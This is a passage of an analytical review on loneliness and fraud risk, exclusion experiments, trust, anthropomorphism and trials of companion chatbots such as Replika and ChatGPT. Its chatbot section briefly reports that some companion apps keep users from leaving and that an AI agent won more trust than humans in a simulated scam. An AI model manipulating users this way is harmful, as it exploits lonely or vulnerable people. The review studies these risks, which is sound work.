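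Police cases from Kyoto show the opposite pattern for living arrangements. Ueno, Arakawa and colleagues (2022), in *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults*, compared 56 fraud victims with 99 other older people and found that the victims more often lived alone and went out less. The study did not measure loneliness. The victims averaged 79 years old and were nearly all women, whereas the people in the national survey averaged 48.

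Living alone was associated with more fraud in Kyoto and less in the Japanese national survey, but with neither among the American mail-fraud victims. Reviewers still combine living alone with loneliness. *Extended editorial*, on fraud in an ageing society, lists "loneliness and/or living alone" as a single risk factor. Loneliness is more consistently associated with fraud than living alone is, at least when people report their own frauds.

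### Losses in romance scams

If wanting company makes people easier to defraud, loneliness should matter most in romance scams. Cole (2024), in *Scammed by Love*, surveyed 31 American victims of online romance scams, 27 of them women, who had lost an average of $133,647. Older victims had lost more (a correlation of 0.58), but neither loneliness nor trust correlated significantly with the amount lost.

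This is weak evidence against a link between loneliness and fraud losses. With about 30 people, a correlation has to exceed 0.36 to be statistically significant, and the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.49 or more. Everyone in the study was a victim, so it tested whether loneliness affects how much people lose, not whether it affects who gets defrauded. How much people lose depends partly on how much they have, which may explain why losses rose with age. *Age Modifies the Interactive Effect of Loneliness and Social Support* (Weissberger, 2024) reports that an earlier study of telemarketing fraud found the opposite of Cole's result. Lonelier victims in that study had lost more money and spoke to telemarketers more often.

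### Loneliness and susceptibility scores

The Rush Memory and Aging Project has the longest series of scores on the Rush susceptibility questionnaire. Sur and colleagues analysed yearly data from 1,272 participants aged 65 or over with no known dementia when they joined. About 8.8% reported a fraud in each round, and 24.5% did so at least once. Lonelier participants had higher susceptibility scores.

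To estimate what reducing loneliness might achieve, the researchers fitted statistical models to these data and simulated seven years in which everyone's loneliness stayed at a fixed level. Holding it at 2 or 3 on a five-point scale made no significant difference. Holding it at 1, the lowest possible score, reduced average susceptibility by 6.34%. The average without any change was about 2.6 on a seven-point scale, so even eliminating loneliness lowered it by less than 0.2 points. The working paper (Sur, 2021) describes the effects as small.

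Well-being, which includes having a sense of purpose and being satisfied with life, mattered more. In the simulation, setting it to its maximum lowered susceptibility by 11.19%, and also setting loneliness to its minimum brought the total reduction to 16.71%. The effects were larger for people without a partner. Simulated effects match the true effects of an intervention only if the models include everything that influences both loneliness and susceptibility, which nobody can guarantee.

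Sur and colleagues ran a separate simulation for reported fraud, varying social support instead of loneliness. Consistently high support increased the chance of reporting a fraud, although they had expected it to protect people. Perhaps people with supportive families have someone to point out that a charity was fake, and feel safer admitting it. Sociable people may also meet more fraudsters.

Weissberger surveyed 342 people aged 60 or over in Israel, recruited through research assistants' contacts. People whose loneliness was one standard deviation higher scored 0.35 standard deviations higher on a 17-item scale of vulnerability to financial exploitation. More social support was associated with lower vulnerability and a weaker link between loneliness and vulnerability. Each additional point of loneliness was associated with 1.83 more points of vulnerability among people with little support,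 and 0.92 more among people with a lot. The link was not statistically significant among the oldest participants with a lot of support.

Part of the Israeli result may come from overlap between the loneliness and vulnerability questionnaires. One vulnerability item asks how likely it is that anyone wants to take the respondent's money without permission. If loneliness makes people more alert to threats, as Cacioppo and Hawkley argue, lonely people will answer "likely" more often and score as more vulnerable, even though their suspicion might protect them. The short form of the vulnerability scale also asks how often respondents wish they had someone to talk to about financial decisions, which is close to a question about loneliness.

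The quality of relationships may matter more than their number. Han (2024), in *Financial Exploitation Vulnerability in Older Age*, reports that among 115 older adults, those with deeper relationships scored as less vulnerable, while having a wider circle made no difference. That fits the consistent results for loneliness and the inconsistent ones for living alone.

### Changes within the same person

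Most surveys compare lonely people with other people, who may differ from them in many other ways. *Social dissatisfaction predicts vulnerability to financial exploitation in older adults* (Abrams) instead reports a study at the Keck School of Medicine in Los Angeles that followed 26 adults aged 50 or over for six months and questioned them every two weeks. The researchers asked how often participants had felt lonely, felt rejected, argued with someone or wished for better relationships. They also asked how confident participants were in making big financial decisions, and how often someone had talked them into spending or donating money against their first inclination.

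In *Interpersonal Dysfunction Predicts Subsequent Financial Exploitation Vulnerability in Older Adults*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2022) found that when a person's social life was worse than usual for them, their financial vulnerability tended to be higher two weeks later (a coefficient of 0.08, p = 0.007). Stable traits such as education or a gloomy temperament cannot explain this, because each person was compared with themselves. A rise in vulnerability did not significantly predict a worse social life later (0.25, p = 0.10). But the study had only 26 people, and a real effect could easily produce a p-value of 0.10 in a sample that small, so the study does not rule out effects in both directions.

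Loneliness was only one component of the social measure. A quarrel with a daughter over money would also raise it, and the participant could well feel less confident about money afterwards. The researchers plan a follow-up study of actual incidents of exploitation.

### How well a vulnerability scale predicts fraud

Leguizamon and colleagues tested whether people with high scores on the Perceived Financial Vulnerability Scale were more likely to lose money to fraud later. The scale has six questions about people's awareness of their finances and their worries about them, with totals from 6 to 18. The Health and Retirement Study gave the scale to 1,400 people in 2018. The analysis covers the 304 who had complete data, were asked about fraud in 2022 and had not reported an earlier fraud.

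| Score in 2018 | People | Reported fraud by 2022 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (6–7) | 103 | 2 | 1.9% |
| Medium (8–9) | 105 | 5 | 4.8% |
| High (10–17) | 96 | 12 | 12.5% |

If a high score counts as a warning, the scale caught 12 of the 19 victims, a sensitivity of 63%. It correctly gave no warning for 71% of the people who stayed free of fraud (its specificity). Most warnings were nevertheless false, because fraud was rare. The chance that a person with a warning becomes a victim is

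sensitivity × base rate / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

A high score doubles the risk of fraud from a base rate of 6.25% to about 13%, but seven out of eight people with a high score report no fraud.

Even these figures are uncertain, because they depend on 19 cases. The 95% interval is about 41% to 81% for the sensitivity and about 7% to 21% for the share of warnings that proved correct. Answers to the six questions are also only modestly consistent with one another (a reliability of 0.56).

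The scale does not measure loneliness, but if six questions designed to detect financial vulnerability predict fraud this weakly, loneliness alone is unlikely to do much better. Weak prediction is a bigger problem for people trying to prevent fraud than for people committing it. A bank that intervened with every high scorer would bother seven people for each one it might help. A fraudster who sends messages at almost no cost loses little from wrong guesses and could profit from concentrating on a group with twice the usual risk.

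Yang, Hackett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological, social, and health-related factors predict risk for financial exploitation*, found a similar gap between vulnerability and experience. They surveyed 933 American adults using the short vulnerability scale and a list of possible experiences in the past year, such as money disappearing or someone overcharging for bad work. The two measures correlated at only 0.33, and fewer than half of the participants fell into the same risk band on both. After excluding the 89 people whose scores disagreed most, the researchers found that low social support accounted for about 4% of the variation in vulnerability scores but only 1% of the variation in reported experiences. A stronger need to belong was also associated with both measures, again more clearly with the vulnerability scores. Studies that rely on these scores may therefore overstate how much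 people's social lives affect whether they are exploited.

### Whether fraud causes loneliness

Fraud could also make people lonely. Victims are often ashamed and hide what happened, and some quarrel with their families over the money. Bai, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization*, reviewed 21 studies of fraud's aftermath. Victims had more depression and anxiety, some withdrew from other people, and many trusted others less. In Madrid, victims had worse mental health regardless of how much they had lost. In a Chinese survey that followed 21,803 people, those who experienced fraud trusted others less afterwards.

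Most of the reviewed studies were interviews or one-off surveys, so they also have trouble establishing cause and effect. Bai and colleagues' table of outcomes doesn't include loneliness, but withdrawal, shame and distrust could all plausibly make someone lonely.

Reverse causation is a serious problem for the surveys of victims. DeLiema and colleagues asked people how lonely they currently felt and how many frauds they had experienced in the previous year. The Japanese studies of loneliness also questioned people after the fraud, and Weissberger acknowledges that vulnerability may lead to loneliness. If each fraud makes a victim somewhat lonelier, people who have suffered ten will be lonelier than people who have suffered one, and the 46% could arise even if loneliness caused no fraud.

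Only studies that followed people over time can help show whether loneliness precedes fraud or follows it. Lichtenberg and Sugarman measured vulnerability before new frauds occurred, but found that depression predicted them. The Rush and Keck studies followed people's social lives, but their results for loneliness concern scores rather than losses. None of these studies shows that loneliness on its own, measured first, predicts money lost later. Sur and colleagues made the same criticism of earlier research in 2021. Both directions may also be true, since a fraud may leave a victim lonelier and loneliness may then make the next fraud more likely. That would fit the many repeat victims on the postal inspectors' list.

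### Depression and cognitive decline as shared causes

Depression could make people both lonely and more vulnerable to fraud, without either causing the other. It makes people withdraw, and it may also reduce the attention they need to check an offer. Cognitive decline could have the same effect by making it harder to keep up a conversation or spot a lie. Depression and cognitive decline often occur together. *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, a systematic review, reports that up to 60% of people with late-life depression also have mild cognitive impairment.

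In Yang and colleagues' national survey, poor mental health accounted for about 20% of the variation in vulnerability scores, several times as much as low social support did. DeLiema and colleagues adjusted for neither depression nor cognitive ability. Weissberger excluded people with diagnosed cognitive conditions but did not adjust for depression. Their estimates for loneliness may therefore include some of the effect of depression and cognitive ability.

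The Keck study and Han's study of deep relationships adjusted for depression, anxiety and cognition, and the links between people's social lives and their vulnerability scores remained. These conditions therefore probably don't fully explain the links, though the adjustment may still be incomplete. Han also reports that, among 97 older adults without significant cognitive impairment, those with a thinner entorhinal cortex felt more financially vulnerable. Alzheimer's disease first shows in this part of the brain, so decline that ordinary tests miss may already affect how people handle money.

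Adjusting for depression can also hide a real effect of loneliness. If loneliness makes people depressed and depression makes them easier to defraud, an analysis that holds depression constant will show little or no effect of loneliness.

### Younger adults

*Financial Fraud Victimization Among Young Adults in Taiwan* points out that fraud researchers have concentrated on older people, but older people may not be the main victims. In Yang and colleagues' national survey, adults under 50 reported far more exploitation than older adults did, by about 0.8 standard deviations, and younger people scored higher on every item of both questionnaires.

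The best data on younger victims come from China. Zhang and Ye (2022), in *The role of social-psychological factors of victimity on victimization of online fraud*, compared 504 people who had reported an online fraud to the police in Zhejiang province with 523 people who had come to police stations for other reasons. The victims' average age was 32. They had about two-thirds of a standard deviation less social support than the comparison group, and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, impulsiveness, trust and recent misfortunes. However, Zhang and Ye did not measure loneliness, and the victims described their social support after the fraud, by which time some may have fallen out with friends or family over it.

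The survey by Kadoya and colleagues is the only large one here that measured loneliness in many adults under 50. They did not test whether the link between loneliness and fraud changes with age, and they did not separate people who had lost money from people who had recognised the fraud before losing any.

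## Experiments on loneliness, trust and persuasion

Surveys can't easily show whether loneliness makes people easier to defraud or fraud makes them lonely. Experiments can separate the two, because researchers randomly choose which volunteers to make feel excluded. In several small experiments, students who had just been rejected gave more, obeyed more or spent more to fit in, but mostly when doing so might win someone's approval. People who have been lonely for a long time trust others less, though they may also be worse at telling who deserves trust.

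### How researchers make people feel excluded

Many experiments use Cyberball, a computer ball-tossing game. Volunteers usually believe they are playing with two other people, but a program controls both. Included volunteers get about a third of the throws. Excluded volunteers get two throws at the start and then spend a few minutes watching the others throw to each other. Psychologists call this ostracism, meaning ignoring and excluding someone.

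*The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) combined 120 experiments that used the game Cyberball, with 11,869 participants in total. Excluded players did worse than included players by an average of 1.36 standard deviations on the first measure after the game, which was most often of mood or of needs such as belonging and self-esteem. About five minutes later the gap was roughly 0.7 standard deviations. Exclusion had weaker effects on how players treated other people, the outcome that matters for persuasion.

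Other researchers use false forecasts of a lonely future, as in the experiments on anthropomorphism. Some first tell volunteers their true extraversion score, which makes the forecast more believable. In a third method, volunteers record a video for a partner, who supposedly watches it and then refuses to meet them. All three methods induce a brief state, not the lasting loneliness that surveys measure.

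### Compliance and spending after exclusion

*Ostracism increases social susceptibility* (Carter-Sowell, Chen and Williams, 2008) tested whether being excluded in Cyberball makes people more likely to comply with a stranger. Sixty-five students at Purdue University played the game and then sat in a waiting room with an actor in a marching-band T-shirt, who asked them to pledge money to the band. Some students got only this request. Others first answered a few easy questions (the foot-in-the-door technique) or first turned down a request for $100 (the door-in-the-face technique). Excluded students pledged more than included students whichever technique the actor used, and exclusion accounted for about 10% of the variation in pledges. Excluded students were also more likely to pledge anything (58% against 32%), but this difference was not statistically significant.

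The three psychologists suggest that ostracised people may be easy targets for salespeople, con artists and cult recruiters. But pledging to the university band is very different from giving in to any of these, and the students had no reason to think the request was dishonest. The experiment also had no neutral group, so the gap could partly come from included students who felt no need to please anyone.

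Riva, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *Orders to Shoot (a camera)*, did have a neutral group. They ordered 62 people to go outside in freezing weather and take 39 different, creative photographs. Excluded people were more likely to obey, while included people did not detectably differ from the neutral group. This suggests that exclusion caused the difference in obedience. But each group had only about 20 people, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of inclusion. It had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if that difference was about 0.9 standard deviations or more.

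*Social Exclusion Causes People to Spend and Consume Strategically* (Mead, Baumeister and colleagues, 2011) reports four experiments on what students will buy to gain acceptance. In the first, 30 students each lost a partner, who either refused to meet them after watching their video or had to leave for a forgotten appointment. While waiting for a new partner, they had $10 to spend in a mock shop. Rejection seems to have changed what they bought more than how much they spent. Eight of the 15 rejected students bought wristbands supporting their university, compared with two of the other 15. Rejected students were no more likely to buy treats for themselves or practical items, and they did not spend significantly more overall ($5.69 against $4.39).

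The second experiment, with 149 students, shows that exclusion can also make people thriftier. Students received a false forecast and then rated products they expected to discuss with a partner. Among students who habitually adapt to the people around them, those given the lonely forecast wanted a luxury watch more if the partner was a lavish spender, and a savings account more if the partner was frugal. The other students showed no such matching. These comparisons are fragile because the design splits 149 people into 12 groups of about a dozen.

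In the third experiment, Mead and colleagues told 151 non-Asian students that their Chinese partner's favourite food was chicken feet, chosen because few of the students would want it. Students with a lonely forecast offered more for it than students with a happy one, but only if the partner would see the offer and then eat with them. On a scale with steps of about a dollar, the lonely-forecast group averaged 3.44 in this condition, compared with 1.88 if the partner would not see the offer and 1.86 if the partner would see it but never meet them. In the fourth experiment, 116 students recalled being included, being excluded, or being ill or injured, and then imagined having a chance to try cocaine. Those who had recalled exclusion were more willing to try it, but only when doing so could help them make friends.

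Mood did not explain the spending results. Students told to expect a lonely future felt somewhat worse, but in the experiments on products and chicken feet their mood was unrelated to their choices. Low self-esteem did not explain the offers for chicken feet either.

These students made sacrifices to win approval only when the other person would know about it and they expected to meet. Romance fraudsters who keep promising to visit create both conditions. A companion chatbot might create similar ones, because it reads everything its user writes and is always available to talk. But nobody in these experiments was trying to please a machine, and most of the experiments involved no actual payments.

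### Failed replications and rejected advice

Mead and colleagues' prediction builds on earlier evidence that exclusion makes people want to connect with someone new. Much of this evidence comes from the six experiments in *Does social exclusion motivate interpersonal reconnection?* (2007). In one, exclusion increased the wish to reconnect by 1.14 standard deviations. In *Three Unsuccessful Attempts to Replicate the Effects of Social Exclusion* (2020), Ng, Leung and colleagues tried to reproduce that result and another, an effect of 2.16 standard deviations on helpful behaviour. Their three studies had 249, 250 and 182 participants, and most of the effects were between 0.12 and 0.25 standard deviations.

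If the true effects on compliance are equally small, the early experiments were unlikely to detect them. To detect an effect of 0.25 standard deviations with 80% power, a comparison of two equal groups needs about 500 people in total. An effect of 0.12 needs about 2,200. The compliance and spending experiments had between 30 and 151, so they may overstate the effects, as the early research on anthropomorphism probably did. Ng and colleagues did not repeat the band pledge or the chicken-feet experiment, so those results may still hold. However, the wish to reconnect is supposed to explain those results, and the replications cast doubt on how strong that wish is.

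Exclusion doesn't seem to make people more cooperative with everyone. Walasek, Juanchich and Sirota found that excluded people cooperated less with the person who had excluded them, but treated unknown players the same way included people did.

The experiment closest to fraud had the opposite result from the band pledge. In *Ostracism Reduces Reliance on Poor Advice from Others during Decision Making* (2015), 245 people were either included or ostracised in a group task and then made a series of decisions. Some received bad advice from a previous participant, and others received misleading feedback about their rewards. Ostracised people discounted the bad advice and made better decisions than included people. They did worse with misleading feedback because they relied on it more. A second experiment with 105 people found the same pattern, even though participants were told that the adviser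 had taken no part in the group task.

These results are consistent if exclusion makes people more eager to please but not more credulous. The band member was in the room and the partner was about to arrive, so saying yes could win their approval. The adviser had already left, so following the advice would have pleased nobody. Fraudsters usually need a victim to like them enough to go along and also to believe the lie. Exclusion may make people more willing to go along but less likely to believe the lie.

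How exclusion affects users' reliance on a chatbot may depend on whether they treat its answers as somebody's advice or as neutral information. If they treat them as information, the feedback result suggests that exclusion could make them rely on the chatbot more. Seeing the chatbot as human might then make a recently excluded user more sceptical of its recommendations, the opposite of what the argument about lonely users assumes. This is only a possibility, because no one in the experiment used a chatbot.

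### Trust among chronically lonely people

Lieberz, Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues (2021), in *Loneliness and the Social Brain*, screened 3,678 adults and selected 42 with high loneliness scores and 40 with low ones. The lonely group reported trusting other people less, by about one standard deviation, and preferred to stand 3 to 20 centimetres farther from a stranger. Comparing the two ends of a large sample makes differences look bigger than they are among people in general, most of whom fall in between.

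Both groups also played a trust game, in which an investor chooses how much money to hand to another player, who may return a share of the proceeds. Lonely people invested less in this game, and also in a comparison game that involved risk but didn't require trusting a person. The gap was not detectably larger in the trust game, so lonely people may be cautious about losing money in general. The difference was also barely significant (p = 0.0495).

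Before the games, participants had a friendly conversation with an experimenter. Lonely and non-lonely participants both rated it as very pleasant, but it improved only the non-lonely participants' mood. If lonely people get less out of a pleasant conversation, a friendly stranger has less to offer them, and perhaps a friendly chatbot does too. But people may also come back for more if each conversation leaves them unsatisfied.

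A single investment shows how people treat a stranger, while repeated games also show whether they learn who is reliable, which matters more in a fraud lasting weeks. In the repeated game in *Willingness to trust is reduced by loneliness and paranoia*, lonelier players placed less trust than other players in partners who returned a lot of money, and more trust in partners who returned little. Lonelier players were more likely to share either very large or very small amounts. *Age and loneliness relate to reduced trust learning* also links loneliness to poorer learning about whom to trust. In that study, 62 younger and 52 older adults each played 20 rounds with two partners.

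This pattern is worse for lonely people than plain suspicion would be, because they lose out with honest partners and do not fully protect themselves from dishonest ones. It may also help explain why, in surveys, they report less trust but more fraud. The evidence is still thin. The estimate for reliable partners has a 90% interval that only just excludes zero, and it concerns players who were both lonelier and more paranoid, so loneliness may not explain the whole effect.

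### Brief exclusion and lasting loneliness

The two sets of experiments would be consistent if brief exclusion increased the wish to please and lasting loneliness increased suspicion. Kipling Williams, who helped to develop Cyberball, proposed that people respond to exclusion in three stages. First it hurts, almost as a reflex. They then reflect on it and try to repair the damage, for instance by making themselves agreeable. If the exclusion continues for months or years, they resign themselves to it and become helpless, alienated and depressed.

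Some evidence fits the proposal. Excluded students pledged more to the marching band, whereas lonely people are less likely to donate to organisations, according to a marketing researcher interviewed in the University of Iowa's *People who feel they don't have enough friends shop differently*. Responses to friendliness may also change over time. In *It will (never) stop hurting* (Büttner, Jauch and colleagues, 2024), 194 British adults played Cyberball three times over about a week. Repeatedly excluded players became more sensitive to being included, while the chronically lonely people in Lieberz and colleagues' study did not feel better after a pleasant conversation. These studies measured different things, though, so the contrast is only suggestive.

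Other results do not fit. The ostracised people who rejected bad advice had been excluded only minutes earlier, so suspicion does not take years to develop. Lasting loneliness doesn't remove the wish to please, either. *The Lonely Consumer*, by Wang, Zhu and Shiv, reports three studies of shoppers in which lonely people preferred products that a minority endorsed, but switched to the majority's choice when others would see it, because they feared that people would judge them. Behaviour also depended on who was watching in the chicken-feet experiment, even though that experiment induced loneliness and the shopper studies measured it.

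Büttner and colleagues also tested whether people get used to exclusion. In their second study, of 183 people, a new exclusion hurt those who had felt excluded in daily life for months as much as everyone else. Chronically excluded people were more distressed to begin with, and the new exclusion added to that. A lonely person may therefore be wary in general and still be eager to please just after being excluded. The study measured only distress, not whether chronically excluded people would also comply more.

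A person in Williams's last stage, resignation, might refuse a fraudster out of apathy rather than suspicion, or give in because resistance seems pointless. Carter-Sowell notes in *Salting a wound, building a callous, or throwing in the towel?* that this stage has received little study. A proper test of the proposal would socially exclude both lonely and contented people and then have someone make them a dishonest offer, which none of these experiments does. It is plausible that brief and lasting exclusion have different effects, but whether people can win approval by complying explains more of the results.

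### Human-like machines and trust

It is hard to test whether people trust a machine more because they see it as human. Freire and colleagues distinguish anthropomorphism from anthropomorphic design, which is what developers build into a system, such as a name, a voice or emotional language. An experimenter can randomly assign the design but not how people interpret it. If people trust a chatbot more when it has a name and a warm manner, the warmth may have raised their trust directly, without making the chatbot seem more human. An experiment therefore has to measure how human the system seems to users, and even then it can't easily separate the effect of seeming human from the direct effect of the design.

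It also matters which human traits people attribute to a chatbot. Psychologists who study how people perceive minds often separate agency, such as planning and self-control, from experience, such as feeling pain or pleasure. A user might follow a chatbot's investment advice because it seems able to plan, but keep paying for a subscription because it seems able to feel abandoned. A single score for anthropomorphism or a single question about trust would not distinguish these cases. It is also much easier to say that a chatbot is trustworthy than to act on its advice when that means giving something up.

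People can respond socially to machines without seeing them as human. Earlier Cyberball experiments found that exclusion was just as distressing when volunteers knew that a computer controlled the other players. Büttner and colleagues relied on this finding and told their participants that the players were pre-programmed. Similarly, a chatbot may be able to make people feel accepted without deceiving them about what it is, so reminding lonely users that they are talking to a program might do little to protect them.

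A more human design may not suit lonely people best. *When lonely people encounter anthropomorphic products* found that lonely people preferred moderately human-like products, while people who were not lonely preferred the most human-like ones. The two experiments had 186 and 553 participants, and the first was about mobile phones. Perhaps lonely people feel that a product that seems too human could reject them. But liking a phone's design is very different from trusting a chatbot's recommendations.

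None of the experiments in this section tests whether loneliness moderates persuasion by a language model, that is, whether the same message from the model persuades lonely people more than others. Such a test needs a large sample. Hartgerink and colleagues calculated that detecting a moderator's typical effect in Cyberball studies, both just after the game and later, would take 2,186 people. The studies that set out to test a moderator had an average of 110. So if a persuasion experiment with a few hundred participants measured loneliness and found no difference, the result might tell researchers very little.

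### Multiplying the links

Suppose, purely for illustration, that loneliness predicts anthropomorphism at 0.2 and that anthropomorphism predicts trust in a chatbot at 0.3. Both figures are in standard deviations, so a person one standard deviation lonelier than average would be 0.2 standard deviations higher on anthropomorphism. The path from loneliness to trust through anthropomorphism is the product of the two:

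0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

If anthropomorphism were the only link between loneliness and trust, the two would correlate at 0.06, and loneliness would account for 0.36% of the variation in trust (0.06²). The lonelier of two randomly chosen people would also be the more trusting 52% of the time, assuming that both traits are normally distributed. Detecting the correlation with 80% power would take about 2,200 people. Even 0.06 may be too high, since the largest study of chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism points to a correlation between them of about 0.1 or less, which would halve the estimate to 0.03. Trust does not always lead to compliance either. If trust predicted compliance at 0.5, the original estimate of 0.06 for trust would become 0.03 for compliance.

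The multiplication works only if each link is causal and roughly linear, and nothing else, such as depression or curiosity about technology, drives both sides of it. Anthropomorphism must also increase trust equally in lonely and contented people. If it increased trust much more in lonely people, multiplying the averages would understate the risk to them. Unreliable questionnaires would make both figures too low, and selective publication would make them too high.

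Loneliness may also affect trust directly. If lonely people trusted chatbots less for other reasons, with a direct effect of −0.10, adding the effect of 0.06 through anthropomorphism would give a total of −0.04, so they would trust chatbots slightly less overall despite anthropomorphising them more. If they valued the company enough to trust a chatbot they regarded as a mere program, the direct effect would be positive and could be much larger than 0.06. On their own, the two correlations of 0.2 and 0.3 are mathematically compatible with a correlation between loneliness and trust of anywhere from −0.87 to 0.99, so researchers have to measure loneliness and trust in the same people to find out which is true.

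## Experiments with chatbots and AI-run scams

Trials lasting three or four weeks have found no clear effect of chatbots on loneliness. Shorter experiments show that some companion apps can keep users from leaving when they try to, and that an AI agent can gain more trust than human operators in a simulated scam. Few of these experiments compare lonely people with others, so most conclusions drawn from them about lonely users are inferences.

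### Three weeks with a companion chatbot

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to one of two daily tasks for 21 days. One group chatted by text with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, for at least ten minutes a day. The other spent the same time on word games such as Wordle. Both tasks involve typing alone on a phone or computer, so any difference between the groups should come from the chatbot and not from having a daily routine. Of the 183 adults, 155 finished, 78 in the Replika group and 77 in the games group.

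Participants filled in the full 20-item UCLA scale at the start and after each week. The groups did not differ detectably in loneliness, in satisfaction with their social lives, or in how much they thought the task had affected their relationships. With groups of this size, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a smaller benefit or harm.

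The groups did differ in how much they wanted company. After one week, the Replika group averaged 1.95 on a five-point scale and the word-game group 1.46. The gap was similar after two weeks and had disappeared by the third. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a stronger wish to connect with other people. But the three questions ask only whether respondents want someone to talk to, support or company "right now", so respondents might have had Replika in mind.

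People who were lonelier at the start did not see Replika as more human later on (a correlation of 0.03). The measure suits chatbots better than the older questionnaire about cars and mountains because its 22 items cover whether Replika itself can feel love or pain, can make plans, is conscious and seems lifelike. But with 78 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.19 to 0.25, so there may be no link or a modest one.

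The wish for company at the start did predict anthropomorphism, with a correlation of 0.40 (roughly 0.19 to 0.57). Attachment anxiety also predicted it in a 2016 study by Bartz's team. In both studies, wanting closeness was a better predictor than loneliness. Enthusiasm for AI was also linked to anthropomorphism. When Guingrich and Graziano searched 29 personal characteristics for the best predictors, the more conservative of their two models kept six: the wish for company and five beliefs about AI or attitudes towards it.

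### Why the mediation result is weaker

People who saw Replika as more human also reported that it had affected their social lives more (a correlation of 0.52), mostly for the better. Guingrich and Graziano combined this link with the previous one in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the association between two things runs through a third. The wish for company predicted anthropomorphism with a coefficient of 0.54, and anthropomorphism predicted reported social impact with a coefficient of 0.30. The indirect path is the product:

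0.54 × 0.30 ≈ 0.16

The total association between the wish for company and social impact was 0.29. Anthropomorphism accounted for about 0.16 of this, a little over half (95% interval 0.03 to 0.33). The remaining 0.13 was not statistically significant.

This is weaker evidence than the comparison between Replika and the word games. People were randomly assigned to use one or the other, so the two groups should have been alike on average in every other way. But people's desire for company and their tendency to see a chatbot as human were not randomly assigned, and people who differ in those respects differ in others too. For example, someone excited about AI may see Replika as more human and also credit it with a good week with friends, even if neither belief causes the other.

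In the word-game group, people who attributed more human qualities to the games also reported a larger effect on their social lives. The coefficient was 0.31, almost the same as for Replika. It seems unlikely that seeing a word game as human-like changed people's friendships. A simpler explanation is that some people give high ratings to everything, and the Replika group presumably included such people too. The link between wanting company and anthropomorphism looks more specific to the chatbot, since the coefficient for the games was only 0.08.

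The timing of the measurements also supports only part of the causal explanation. Participants reported their wish for company before they knew which task they would get, but they rated how human the chatbot seemed and its social impact in the same surveys. The impact measure was two questions about how helpful or harmful the chatbot had been. On a separate 18-item scale of social health, people who anthropomorphised the chatbot more scored no differently from the others.

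### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that randomly varied how human a chatbot sounded. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Each person used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and was told to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked, which made nine combinations.

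The trial measured loneliness, contact with other people, compulsive use of the chatbot and emotional dependence on it. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for emotional support in a way that displaces other relationships or is hard to give up. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on these outcomes, according to the paper's revised abstract of October 2025. But people who chose to talk for longer ended the month lonelier (coefficient 0.03), more emotionally dependent (0.10) and with less human contact (−0.05), after adjustment for their starting scores. These are small associations on scales of four to six points.

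The first version of the paper, from March 2025, was more favourable to voice, reporting that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. However, those comparisons adjusted for how long people talked, which partly undoes the random assignment, because the expressive voice led people to talk for longer (an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text). Matching people at six minutes a day, for example, compares typical users of the expressive voice with unusually keen users of text.

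The link between heavier use and loneliness is correlational, because participants chose how long to talk. A break-up in the second week, for example, could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to the chatbot, and adjusting for loneliness at the start would not correct for this. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did contact with other people, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

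"Heavy use" in this trial was also modest. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. Most participants had never used a companion chatbot.

Guingrich and Graziano found little sign of a lasting habit among their participants. Four weeks after the trial ended, 14 of the 65 respondents in the Replika group (22%) had kept using it, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group (62%). But people paid to try a companion chatbot may respond very differently from people who seek one out. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a survey in which existing Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member.

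### Teenagers and a chatbot that talks like a friend

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) studied which young people prefer a chatbot that talks like a friend. They recruited 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. Everyone read two short transcripts in which a chatbot advises a student whose ideas were ignored by classmates. In one, the chatbot's replies are warm and personal and include promises such as "I've got your back". In the other, the replies offer similar advice in a neutral tone and mention that AI has no feelings.

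Of the 253 children who chose a style or liked both equally, 66.8% preferred the friend-like chatbot and 13.8% the transparent one. Parents choosing for their children also preferred the friend-like chatbot, but by a smaller margin (53.4% to 28.8%). On five-point scales, the children rated the friend-like chatbot as more human (4.03 against 3.30), more trustworthy (3.95 against 3.64) and emotionally closer (3.62 against 2.83). The gap in helpfulness (4.29 against 3.88) was not statistically significant, but it was larger than the gap in trust, which casts doubt on Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the children found both styles similarly helpful. Reminding children that a chatbot has no feelings may make it seem less useful as well as less human.

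Children who preferred the friend-like style were in some ways worse off than those who preferred the transparent one. Their parents rated their family relationships lower (46.6 against 51.9, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10), and the children reported more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9) and more stress.

The evidence on loneliness is weaker. Kim and colleagues used a "social isolation" questionnaire, but its items are about feeling left out and lacking companionship, so it comes close to measuring loneliness. Children who preferred the friend-like chatbot averaged 16.8 on a scale from 8 to 40, compared with 14.0 for those who preferred the transparent one. The difference, nearly 0.4 standard deviations, was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only about 35 children preferred the transparent chatbot, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of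 that size.

The children only read a transcript of someone else's conversation, and liking it is very different from depending on a chatbot. The results suggest which children a warm chatbot might attract, but not whether it would harm them.

### Replies to users who say goodbye

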